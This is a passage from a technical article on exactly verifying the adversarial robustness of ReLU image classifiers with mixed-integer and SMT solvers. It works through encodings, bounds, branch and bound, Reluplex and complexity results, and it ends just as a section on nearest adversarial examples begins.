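# Exact verification of adversarially trained networks with mixed-integer and SMT solvers

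## Adversarial training and the limits of testing by attack

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures, but someone with access to a network can usually alter the pixels of a correctly classified picture so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet the network returns a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training is a defence in which an attack program searches for adversarial examples against the network during training, and the network trains on whatever the program finds.

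Developers then usually test the finished network by attacking it again. If the attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example near that image, or the attack may have missed one. Exact verification determines which is true by using a solver, a general-purpose program for systems of constraints, which either finds a nearby adversarial example or proves that none exists. This is slower than running an attack, and the classic experiments all used small networks.

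### Networks, perturbation sets and robustness

The networks in these experiments use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. For an image $x$, written as a list of pixel values, a network with $k$ layers of weights computes

$$z_0 = x, \qquad \hat z_i = W_i z_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0), \qquad f(x) = \hat z_k .$$

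Training sets the weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one number per label, called a logit. The network predicts the label with the largest logit. Since every step is either linear or a comparison with zero, the network is piecewise linear, a property that solvers depend on. The space of images splits into regions, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the pixels.

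What counts as a "tiny" change needs a definition. The perturbation set of $x$ is the set of all inputs an attacker may use in its place, and most of the literature takes

$$S_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j\},$$

with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. This is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ε (the $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel). MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, so at ε = 0.1 the attacker may move all 784 at once, each by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a common choice is 8/255. The ball is a convention and a rough one. It does have a natural ceiling: as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out, an attacker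 who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier survives that.

Let $y$ be the correct label. The network is robust at $x$ if the margin

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x')$$

stays positive for every $x'$ in $S_\varepsilon(x)$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images at which this holds, and adversarial error is one minus that share. One can also drop the fixed ε and look for the nearest input that the network misclassifies. The distance to it is the minimum adversarial distortion of $x$. The two measures are closely related, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, noted: a program that can decide robustness at a given ε can also find the minimum distortion, by trying one ε after another in a binary search.

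### The attack and the training objective

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with parameters θ, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The attacker wants a point in the perturbation set where the loss is high. The cheapest attempt is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

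$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss, and FGSM pushes every pixel the full distance ε that way. If the loss were linear over the whole ball this would be the best possible attack. It usually isn't linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

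$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any pixel that leaves its allowed range to the edge of that range. PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball, and an attacker with more time can restart it from many random points and keep the worst result.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, which has since become the standard statement of adversarial training:

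$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the input in each ball with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the trainer's search for parameters that keep even that loss low. If this worst-case loss were nearly zero, then by definition no allowed perturbation could fool the network.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum quickly, so the trainer runs PGD on each training image and takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the point PGD returns. The justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at a true inner maximiser yields a direction that lowers the maximum. The theorem's conditions fail here because ReLUs are not differentiable everywhere and PGD only finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on experiments, in which the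 adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The loss at PGD's output can never exceed the true maximum, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Tjeng and colleagues observed. Reducing this lower bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss also falls. Certified training instead minimises a provable upper bound, which does give a guarantee, though the bound may be far above the true value.

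### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

Suppose a test set has 100 images. The network misclassifies 10 of them, either as given or after an attack perturbs them, so the attack estimate of robust accuracy is 90%. Anyone can confirm those 10 failures by running the misclassified images through the network. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the other 90, so the true robust accuracy is at most 90%.

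Now suppose a verifier checks the 90 images that survived the attack and proves 80 of them robust before it times out. The provable robust accuracy is then 80%. The other ten images remain undecided, so the exact robust accuracy lies between 80% and 90%. If more computing time yields adversarial examples for three of them and proofs for the other seven, the exact robust accuracy is 87%, and the original attack's estimate of 90% was three points too high.

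Unlike ordinary statistical noise, the error in an attack estimate always has the same sign, because an attack can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, wrote $L$ for the true average worst-case loss and $\hat L$ for the average loss at the points a particular attack returns, and called the difference $L - \hat L$ the network's "obscurity" to that attack. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate, and a bigger test set brings it closer to the true value. With an attack, a bigger test set only makes the estimate of $\hat L$ more precise and leaves the obscurity unchanged.

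A defence that hides its gradients can appear far more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues replaced the gradient with an attack that estimates slopes by evaluating the network at pairs of nearby points. This attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, from 75% to below 10%, and that of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, from 75% to zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD training did well in both studies. It kept about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues judged that it did not hide its gradients. This does not prove that PGD training is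 robust because, as they noted, a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one method that works.

Attacks have since become stronger and more uniform. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks, as the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models with good reported numbers lost much of their accuracy under it. The latter paper traces the popular use of "robust accuracy" to Mądry and colleagues, meaning accuracy under a fixed number of PGD steps. This estimate depends on the attack used. A better attack tightens the upper bound on true robust accuracy but never supplies a lower bound.

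Verifiers give lower bounds. An incomplete verifier uses a simplified outer bound on the network, a set that contains every output the network can produce over the perturbation set, plus some it cannot. If every output in this larger set gives the correct label, the image is robust. If some output gives a different label, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that output. A complete verifier uses the exact set of outputs and, given enough time, always returns a proof of robustness or an adversarial example.

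Exact verification can take too long to be practical. A ReLU is stable if it stays on, or stays off, over the whole perturbation set, and a solver can then replace it with a linear function. If a ReLU is unstable, the solver may have to consider both cases, so $n$ unstable ReLUs can mean up to $2^n$ combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The number of unstable ReLUs can matter more than the total size of the network. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

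Most exact verification uses one of two kinds of solver. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver handles optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables encode which ReLUs are on. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether logical combinations of linear constraints can all hold. With a time limit, either kind may leave some images undecided, and even a complete verifier then gives only a provable robust accuracy. If that figure is low, the network may be fragile, or the proofs may just have been too slow to finish.

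### The case for trusting PGD

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD might be good enough. An attack is first-order if it uses only the value of the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. They conjectured that no first-order attack will find significantly better maxima than PGD does, which would make a network robust to PGD robust to all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system is secure if it resists an adversary with limited computing power. Almost everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients, so first-order attacks include most of what a real attacker would try.

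Their main evidence came from restarts. For five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball, each time until the loss levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. If 100,000 runs don't find a loss much higher than that of a typical run, a better gradient method probably won't either. Other attacks gave similar results. On the adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and 94.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss function.

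This is decent evidence about which maxima gradients can find, but much weaker evidence about which maxima exist. The paper notes that its exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". Random restarts do little to rule out such maxima. If a share $p$ of starting points leads to a given maximum, then $n$ independent restarts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = one in a million and $n$ = 100,000, that is about 90%. Far smaller shares can easily occur in 784 dimensions, where a box half as wide as the ball in every direction fills $2^{-784}$ of its volume, roughly $10^{-236}$. Random starts will almost certainly never land in such a box, so the attack can find a maximum inside it only if the gradients outside point inwards.

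A narrow band of losses also doesn't settle the label. An image counts as robust or not according to the sign of the margin, and for an image near the boundary a slightly higher loss is enough to flip it. The MNIST results show this happening:

| PGD steps | Restarts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Accuracy falls by 3.9 percentage points, or about 390 of the 10,000 test images, between the weakest and the strongest setting. These figures do not show where the decline would stop.

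A network can also overfit to the training attack, becoming good at the particular inputs the attack generates while staying weak on others. Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. It scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% on FGSM images and 0.0% under PGD. Its higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones shows that it had learned patterns specific to the attack. They explained that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can fit.

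PGD examples are more varied, and a PGD-trained network did withstand the other attacks of its day. Still, it could fail in the same way, by fitting the points PGD reaches while remaining vulnerable at points it doesn't. Variants of adversarial training that need less computation remain prone to sudden collapse. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with one such variant, FreeAT, kept 40.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, 28.04% at 12/255 and 0% at 16/255.

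Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, called it an open question whether training on strong attacks such as PGD increases robustness to all attacks or only stops the current ones. Testing with more attacks could not settle this, but a complete verifier can, at least for a particular network, perturbation set and collection of images, because a proof covers every point in the set, however an attack might reach it. It remains to measure how far the attack estimate lies from the exact robust accuracy, and whether adversarial training pushes the nearest adversarial example further away, so that the defence also works against attacks not yet invented.

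## How mixed-integer and SMT solvers decide robustness exactly

To decide whether a network is robust at an image, a complete verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input $x'$ in the perturbation set whose margin $m(x')$ is zero or negative. Everything in this search except the ReLUs is linear. The limits on the pixels are linear inequalities, the weights and biases give linear equations, and the margin over any one wrong label is a difference of two logits. Without the ReLUs, minimising that margin would be a linear program (LP), which computers can solve in polynomial time. Mixed-integer and SMT solvers both break the ReLUs into linear pieces, and they differ mainly in when they choose a piece.

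A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5,\, 0), \qquad m = h_2 - h_1 - 0.25 .$$

The "image" is the point (0.5, 0.5). At this point $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 0.5$ and the margin is 0.25, so the network classifies it correctly. At ε = 0.1 an attacker can set each input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the verifier must determine whether the margin stays positive over the whole square.

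### The mixed-integer encoding

Take one ReLU, with input $x$ and output $y = \max(x, 0)$ (here $x$ is a single number, not an image). Suppose the verifier already knows that $x$ lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Tjeng and colleagues described the ReLU by four linear inequalities and one binary variable $a$:

$$y \le x - l(1-a), \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

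If $a = 0$, the third inequality becomes $y \le 0$, which together with $y \ge 0$ forces $y = 0$. The second then requires $x \le 0$, so this is the case where the ReLU is off. The first becomes $y \le x - l$, which always holds here because $y = 0$ and $x \ge l$.

If $a = 1$, the first inequality becomes $y \le x$. Together with $y \ge x$, this forces $y = x$. Since $y \ge 0$, the input cannot be negative, so the ReLU is on. The third inequality becomes $y \le u$ and again excludes nothing.

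A stable ReLU needs none of this. If $l \ge 0$ the verifier writes $y = x$, if $u \le 0$ it writes $y = 0$, and in neither case does it add a binary variable. In the example, $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 over the square, so the second ReLU is stable and $h_2$ is simply $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. The input of the first ReLU, $x_1 - x_2$, lies between −0.2 and 0.2. That ReLU is unstable, and its encoding is

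$$h_1 \le x_1 - x_2 + 0.2(1-a), \qquad h_1 \ge x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_1 \le 0.2\,a, \qquad h_1 \ge 0 .$$

A digit classifier has nine wrong labels, and the attacker succeeds if any of their logits exceeds the correct label's logit. Tjeng and colleagues encoded the largest wrong logit with one binary variable for each label that might have it. They first dropped every label whose logit can never be the largest because its upper bound lies below another wrong logit's lower bound. This can remove a good part of the solver's work.

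The same model can be used to find the minimum adversarial distortion. The verifier adds a variable $d$, constrains it to be at least as large as the change in every pixel, requires the network to misclassify, and has the solver minimize $d$.

### Finding the bounds

The encoding is correct for any valid $l$ and $u$, but loose bounds make the solver slow, and most of the craft lies in computing tight ones. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic. To bound a weighted sum from below, it takes the lower bound of every term with a positive weight and the upper bound of every term with a negative weight:

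$$\hat z_i \ge W_i^{+}\, l_{i-1} + W_i^{-}\, u_{i-1},$$

where $W_i^+$ and $W_i^-$ hold the positive and negative weights of layer $i$, and $l_{i-1}$ and $u_{i-1}$ are the bounds on the layer before. In the example $h_2$ is at least 0.3 and $h_1$ at most 0.2, which gives a margin of at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.15.

No input produces that margin, because $h_2$ is 0.3 only at (0.4, 0.4) and $h_1$ is 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4). Interval arithmetic does not account for both ReLUs having the same two inputs, and in a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer.

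Linear programming keeps track of the shared inputs. The verifier keeps all the constraints but lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits on $h_1$ and halving the result removes $a$ altogether:

$$h_1 \le 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 .$$

The margin is then at least $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.85$, which reaches its minimum of −0.05 at (0.4, 0.4). In this solution $a$ is 0.5 and $h_1$ is 0.1, as if the ReLU were half on, but the real network gives $h_1 = 0$ at that point.

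A verifier can bound the input to every ReLU in the network in the same way, by solving one LP to minimise it and another to maximise it. It can also keep the binary variables and solve a full mixed-integer program for each bound. This gives the tightest possible bounds, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables in the earlier layers. If the solver stops early, the bound it has reached is still valid.

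Tjeng and colleagues combined interval arithmetic with slower LPs in what they called progressive tightening. The sign of a ReLU's bounds matters first, so their verifier starts with interval arithmetic and stops if it finds $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$. The ReLU is then stable, and a tighter bound would change nothing. The verifier uses LPs only for the ReLUs that interval arithmetic leaves undecided. It never needs LPs in the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact because the pixels vary independently.

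### Branch and bound

A lower bound of −0.05 is inconclusive because the true minimum could be on either side of zero. The solver therefore branches on $a$, solving the problem once with $a = 0$ and once with $a = 1$.

With $a = 0$, the first ReLU is off and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.75$. With $a = 1$, the ReLU is on and the margin is $2x_2 - 0.75$. The minimum margin over the square is 0.05 in both cases. Since this exact worst margin is positive, the network is robust at (0.5, 0.5) for ε = 0.1.

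In a larger network the branches form a tree. Each node is an LP in which the solver has fixed some binary variables and relaxed the rest. The solver can close a node if its constraints contradict each other, or if its lower bound on the margin is positive, because fixing more variables cannot lower that bound. A positive bound high in the tree can eliminate millions of combinations at once. If an LP solution has only whole-number values for the binary variables and a negative margin, it is a real adversarial example and the search ends. Otherwise the solver branches on another binary variable.

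Repeating the calculation for a general ε shows how much each step gains.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.1 | Certifies all ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.25 − 4ε | −0.15 | 0.0625 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.25 − 3ε | −0.05 | 0.083 |
| Branching on $h_1$ | 0.25 − 2ε | 0.05 | 0.125 |

At ε = 0.125 the attacker can reach (0.375, 0.375), where the margin is exactly zero, so the last row gives the true robustness limit. Interval arithmetic certifies robustness only up to half that radius.

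Gaps of this size also occur in networks trained on real data. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact minimum distortions for 100 MNIST images on small, ordinarily trained networks and compared them with the lower bounds from four incomplete verifiers. In the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the best lower bound was less than half the true distortion, and the gap grew with depth. Incomplete verifiers do better on networks trained specifically for them. PGD training doesn't optimize for any verifier, so a poor score from an incomplete verifier is only weak evidence that a PGD-trained network isn't robust.

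Besides branching, a solver can close the gap by adding inequalities that tighten the relaxation. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, showed that the encoding above is as tight as possible for a ReLU whose input is a single variable, but generally not for one whose input is a weighted sum, as in networks. In the example, $x_2$ is at least 0.4, so $h_1$ cannot exceed $x_1 - 0.4$, but the relaxation allows it to. With that inequality added, the margin is at least $x_2 - 0.35$, which is at least 0.05. The solver gets this exact answer without branching.

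The slack can be much larger with more inputs. For a ReLU that adds up $n$ inputs, each between −γ and γ (with $n$ even), Anderson and colleagues found a corner of the box where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows $n\gamma/2$. They also gave a method that finds an inequality that the current solution violates, in time proportional to the number of inputs. Adding a few rounds of these inequalities could speed up the commercial solver Gurobi by orders of magnitude on MNIST verification problems. Newer verifiers, such as the one in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), keep the branching but replace the LPs with bounds that take less computation and run in parallel on graphics processors.

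### Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLUs

An SMT solver normally combines two programs, one that handles the logic and chooses between alternatives, and one that checks whether a set of linear constraints can all hold at once. The obvious way to encode a ReLU is as an "or": either the input is at most zero and the output is zero, or the input is at least zero and the output equals it. The first program then has to work through the combinations of these cases one by one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed that this work grew exponentially in practice and found the approach usable only for very small networks. Their solver, also called Reluplex (for "ReLU with simplex"), delays choosing between the two cases for as long as possible.

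It builds on the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. The basic variables are weighted sums of the others. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, and it then recomputes the basic ones so that all equations still hold. When a basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver swaps it (a pivot) with a non-basic variable whose bounds still allow the needed change, and then corrects the out-of-bounds value. If no such non-basic variable exists, the constraints have no solution. If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution.

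Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and at first doesn't require the output to equal the ReLU of the input. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Use simplex to bring all variables within their bounds.
2. Look for a ReLU whose output variable differs from max(0, input). If there is none, stop and report the current values as a counterexample.
3. Repair one such ReLU, either by changing its output to match its input or by changing its input to match its output, with a pivot first if necessary. This may push other variables out of bounds, so go back to step 1.
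4. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split the problem into one copy where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs, a number that worked well in their tests.

If every copy ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the network is robust.

In the earlier example, with the second ReLU already replaced by its linear function, the solver looks for a point in the square with $m \le 0$. Suppose it starts at (0.4, 0.4) with $h_1 = 0$. The margin is 0.05, which is too high, so simplex raises $h_1$ to 0.05 to bring the margin to zero. This violates the remaining ReLU constraint, because the output is now 0.05 but the input, $x_1 - x_2$, is 0. The solver can repair this by raising $x_1$ to 0.45. That also raises $h_2$, so $h_1$ has to rise to 0.10 to keep the margin at zero, and the ReLU's output is again 0.05 too high.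 Each further repair of this kind raises $x_1$ by 0.05 and leaves the gap unchanged, until raising $x_1$ again would take the point outside the square.

The solver therefore splits on the ReLU. The margin is at least 0.05 whether the ReLU is off or on, as in the mixed-integer version, so both cases contradict $m \le 0$. At ε = 0.15 the search would have ended immediately, because the corner (0.35, 0.35) has a margin of −0.05 with $h_1 = 0$ and already satisfies all bounds and both ReLU constraints. The solver would return that corner as an adversarial example.

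Reluplex can often avoid this split because it keeps tightening bounds while it searches. A counterexample needs $h_1 \ge h_2 - 0.25$, and $h_2$ is at least 0.3, so $h_1$ must be at least 0.05, which means its ReLU is on. The margin is then $2x_2 - 0.75$, which is at most zero only if $x_2 \le 0.375$. But $x_2$ is at least 0.4 throughout the input square, so no counterexample exists, and the solver has shown this without splitting into cases. This derivation starts from the assumption that the attack succeeds, which interval arithmetic on the inputs does not use.

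On a larger scale, Katz and colleagues often found that once the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed all the others. When a contradiction appears, the solver also identifies which split caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth together. SAT solvers for purely logical problems have long done the same.

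The Reluplex paper used ACAS Xu as its test case, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. It tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network, at five radii. Solving time rose steeply with the radius. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, about 22 minutes at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger radius generally leaves more ReLUs unstable and brings the worst margin closer to zero.

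Reluplex checks whether an adversarial example exists within one given radius, so finding the minimum distortion requires a binary search. Carlini and colleagues started each search with an adversarial example from a conventional attack, used its distance from the original input as the upper limit δ_max, and set the lower limit δ_min to zero. Each adversarial example that Reluplex found lowered δ_max, and each proof that none existed within the tested radius raised δ_min. The search stopped when the two limits were within 0.001 of each other.

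In the example, an attack might return (0.3, 0.3), at distance 0.2. A solver call at 0.1 yields a proof and a call at 0.15 yields an adversarial example, so the true value lies between 0.1 and 0.15. Eight calls in total locate this value, 0.125, to within 0.001. A good first attack reduces the number of calls, which matters because each call can take hours in exact verification.

### Why the mixed-integer route became faster

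Reluplex clearly did best in the first comparison of the two approaches. Katz and colleagues gave six solvers the same eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five, and its logs showed that those five were the ones that required branching. Among the general SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none.

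Within a year Tjeng and colleagues had reversed the order, also with Gurobi. On the task of finding the nearest MNIST adversarial example with a chosen wrong label, in the $\ell_\infty$ distance, their mixed-integer verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. To find out what made the difference from earlier mixed-integer verifiers, they removed one feature at a time and measured the time per test image at ε = 0.1:

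| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Mean nodes explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Without the restricted input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Without asymmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

Progressive tightening halves the time spent computing bounds and leaves the search unchanged, as expected, because it skips only unnecessary work.

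With a "restricted input domain", the verifier computes its bounds over the small ball around the image. Several older verifiers computed them over all possible images and imposed the ball only afterwards. Those bounds can be reused (the 58 seconds exclude a one-off computation of about an hour), but they are far too loose. In the worked example, letting both inputs range from 0 to 1 widens the bounds on $x_1 - x_2$ to −1 and 1. The relaxed margin drops from −0.05 to −0.45, and $h_2$, which was stable, now needs a binary variable too.

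Asymmetric bounds, meaning separate lower and upper bounds on each ReLU's input, matter most. Three of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers used a single large number $M$ for both sides, so they treated an input known to lie between −0.1 and 5 as lying between −5 and 5. This keeps the encoding correct but makes the relaxation much weaker. Nearly all of the extra time this causes is spent on the LPs that compute bounds, presumably because loose bounds in one layer leave more undecided ReLUs in the next. Gurobi's earlier failure on ACAS Xu may therefore have been due more to the encoding than to mixed-integer programming itself.

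These figures come from one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with certified training, which favours tight bounds. They show which features matter, but the times would not carry over to a PGD-trained network of the same shape, on which the full verifier took 136 seconds per image.

The choice of solver also affects the running time and the reported result. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same verifier on the same certified-trained network with Gurobi and two open-source solvers. Gurobi decided every test image, taking 3.5 seconds per image on average. Cbc averaged 18.9 seconds and left 0.52% of the images undecided, while GLPK averaged 35.8 seconds and left 3.8% undecided.

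Some of the hundredfold to thousandfold speed-up over Reluplex may also come from Gurobi, though hardly all of it. Katz and colleagues built the Reluplex prototype on a modified GLPK, and Tjeng and colleagues took its running times from another group's paper rather than rerunning it. Their own verifier ran ten times slower on a different task when they replaced Gurobi with GLPK.

A mixed-integer solver optimises, so it can minimise the distance in one run, whereas Reluplex needs a binary search. For the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of all pixel changes, the mixed-integer model needs only one extra continuous variable per pixel. Carlini and colleagues encoded this distance in Reluplex by writing each absolute value as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - x$, which adds 784 ReLUs for an MNIST image, more than ten times as many as their network had. Reluplex can start without bounds on the inputs, but the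 mixed-integer encoding needs finite $l$ and $u$ for every unstable ReLU. Images meet this requirement because pixels have a fixed range.

### The worst case

The proof that exact verification is NP-complete comes from Katz and colleagues. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. The proof turns the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A negated variable becomes $1 - x$. For a clause with the three terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, one ReLU computes

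$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values. For a formula with $n$ clauses, the sum can reach $n$ only if some assignment satisfies them all. A fast verifier that could decide whether the output reaches $n$ would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in NP.

The original proof had gaps. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these by requiring $\max(0, \tau - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \tau)$ to lie between 0 and τ, for a tiny constant τ. But an input of 0.5 gives 0, so it passes. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired both this step and the other half of the proof, which has to show that a counterexample is always easy to check and had ignored the number of digits needed to write one down. For the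 second repair, they specify whether each ReLU is on or off, which reduces the rest of the problem to an LP.

With $U$ unstable ReLUs, a solver has to solve at most $2^U$ LPs, one for each combination of active and inactive states, so verification takes polynomial time as long as $U$ stays below a fixed number. Solvers usually need far fewer than $2^U$. In one PGD-trained MNIST network tested by Tjeng and colleagues, about 55 of the 400 ReLUs were unstable for an average image, which allows about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ combinations. Their solver explored a mean of 87 branch-and-bound nodes per image and a median of zero, though the hardest image took 103,481.

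Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and also when all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Keeping the number of inputs $d$ small limits how many linear regions the network can have. A network with $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ ReLUs in each hidden layer has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions, which a verifier could check one by one. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common conjecture which implies that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Checking every region is infeasible for inputs with 784 pixels.

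Worst cases can be misleading, though. The simplex method takes exponential time on some contrived problems but is fast on nearly all others. Smoothed analysis explains this by showing that adding a little random noise to the numbers in even the worst problem makes the expected running time of simplex polynomial. The bad problems depend on exact coincidences that noise destroys. If the same held for verification, hard networks would matter little in practice, since a tiny random change to their weights would make them easy to verify.

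*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that no exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time on every network after small random noise is added to its parameters, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly with only a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists think they cannot. In the paper's model, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) then changes every weight and bias independently. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU has at most three inputs.

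The proof again encodes a logical formula, but with four ReLUs per clause. Each satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the output and an unsatisfied one adds nothing, so the largest possible output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together. An older theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied from those in which at least a tenth of the clauses must be unsatisfied. For formulas with $m$ clauses, the largest outputs in these two cases differ by at least $m/30$. Soltanalian set the threshold halfway between them, leaving a margin of at least $m/60$ on each side.

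The noise also moves the output in proportion to $m$, but at this noise level the movement is almost always smaller than $m/60$. The chance that it changes the right answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the original hard problem. If the gap did not grow with the formula, the argument would fail, because the combined noise of thousands of weights would exceed the gap.

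The paper is a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text, so it deserves somewhat more caution than the older results. The theorem also concerns only the worst network an adversary can choose, and does not predict how long verification takes on networks trained on data. The noise affects only the weights and biases, not the perturbation set or the threshold. Soltanalian says that fast exact algorithms may still exist for networks with few unstable ReLUs, a fixed number of inputs, special architectures, or wide margins produced by training.

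## Nearest adversarial examples found with an SMT solver

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to test whether PGD training moves adversarial examples further away. They compared the true distances to the nearest adversarial example for two small MNIST networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. If adversarial training only made adversarial examples harder to find, an attack would report larger distances on the adversarially trained network, but the true distances would hardly change.

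### Ninety problems per network

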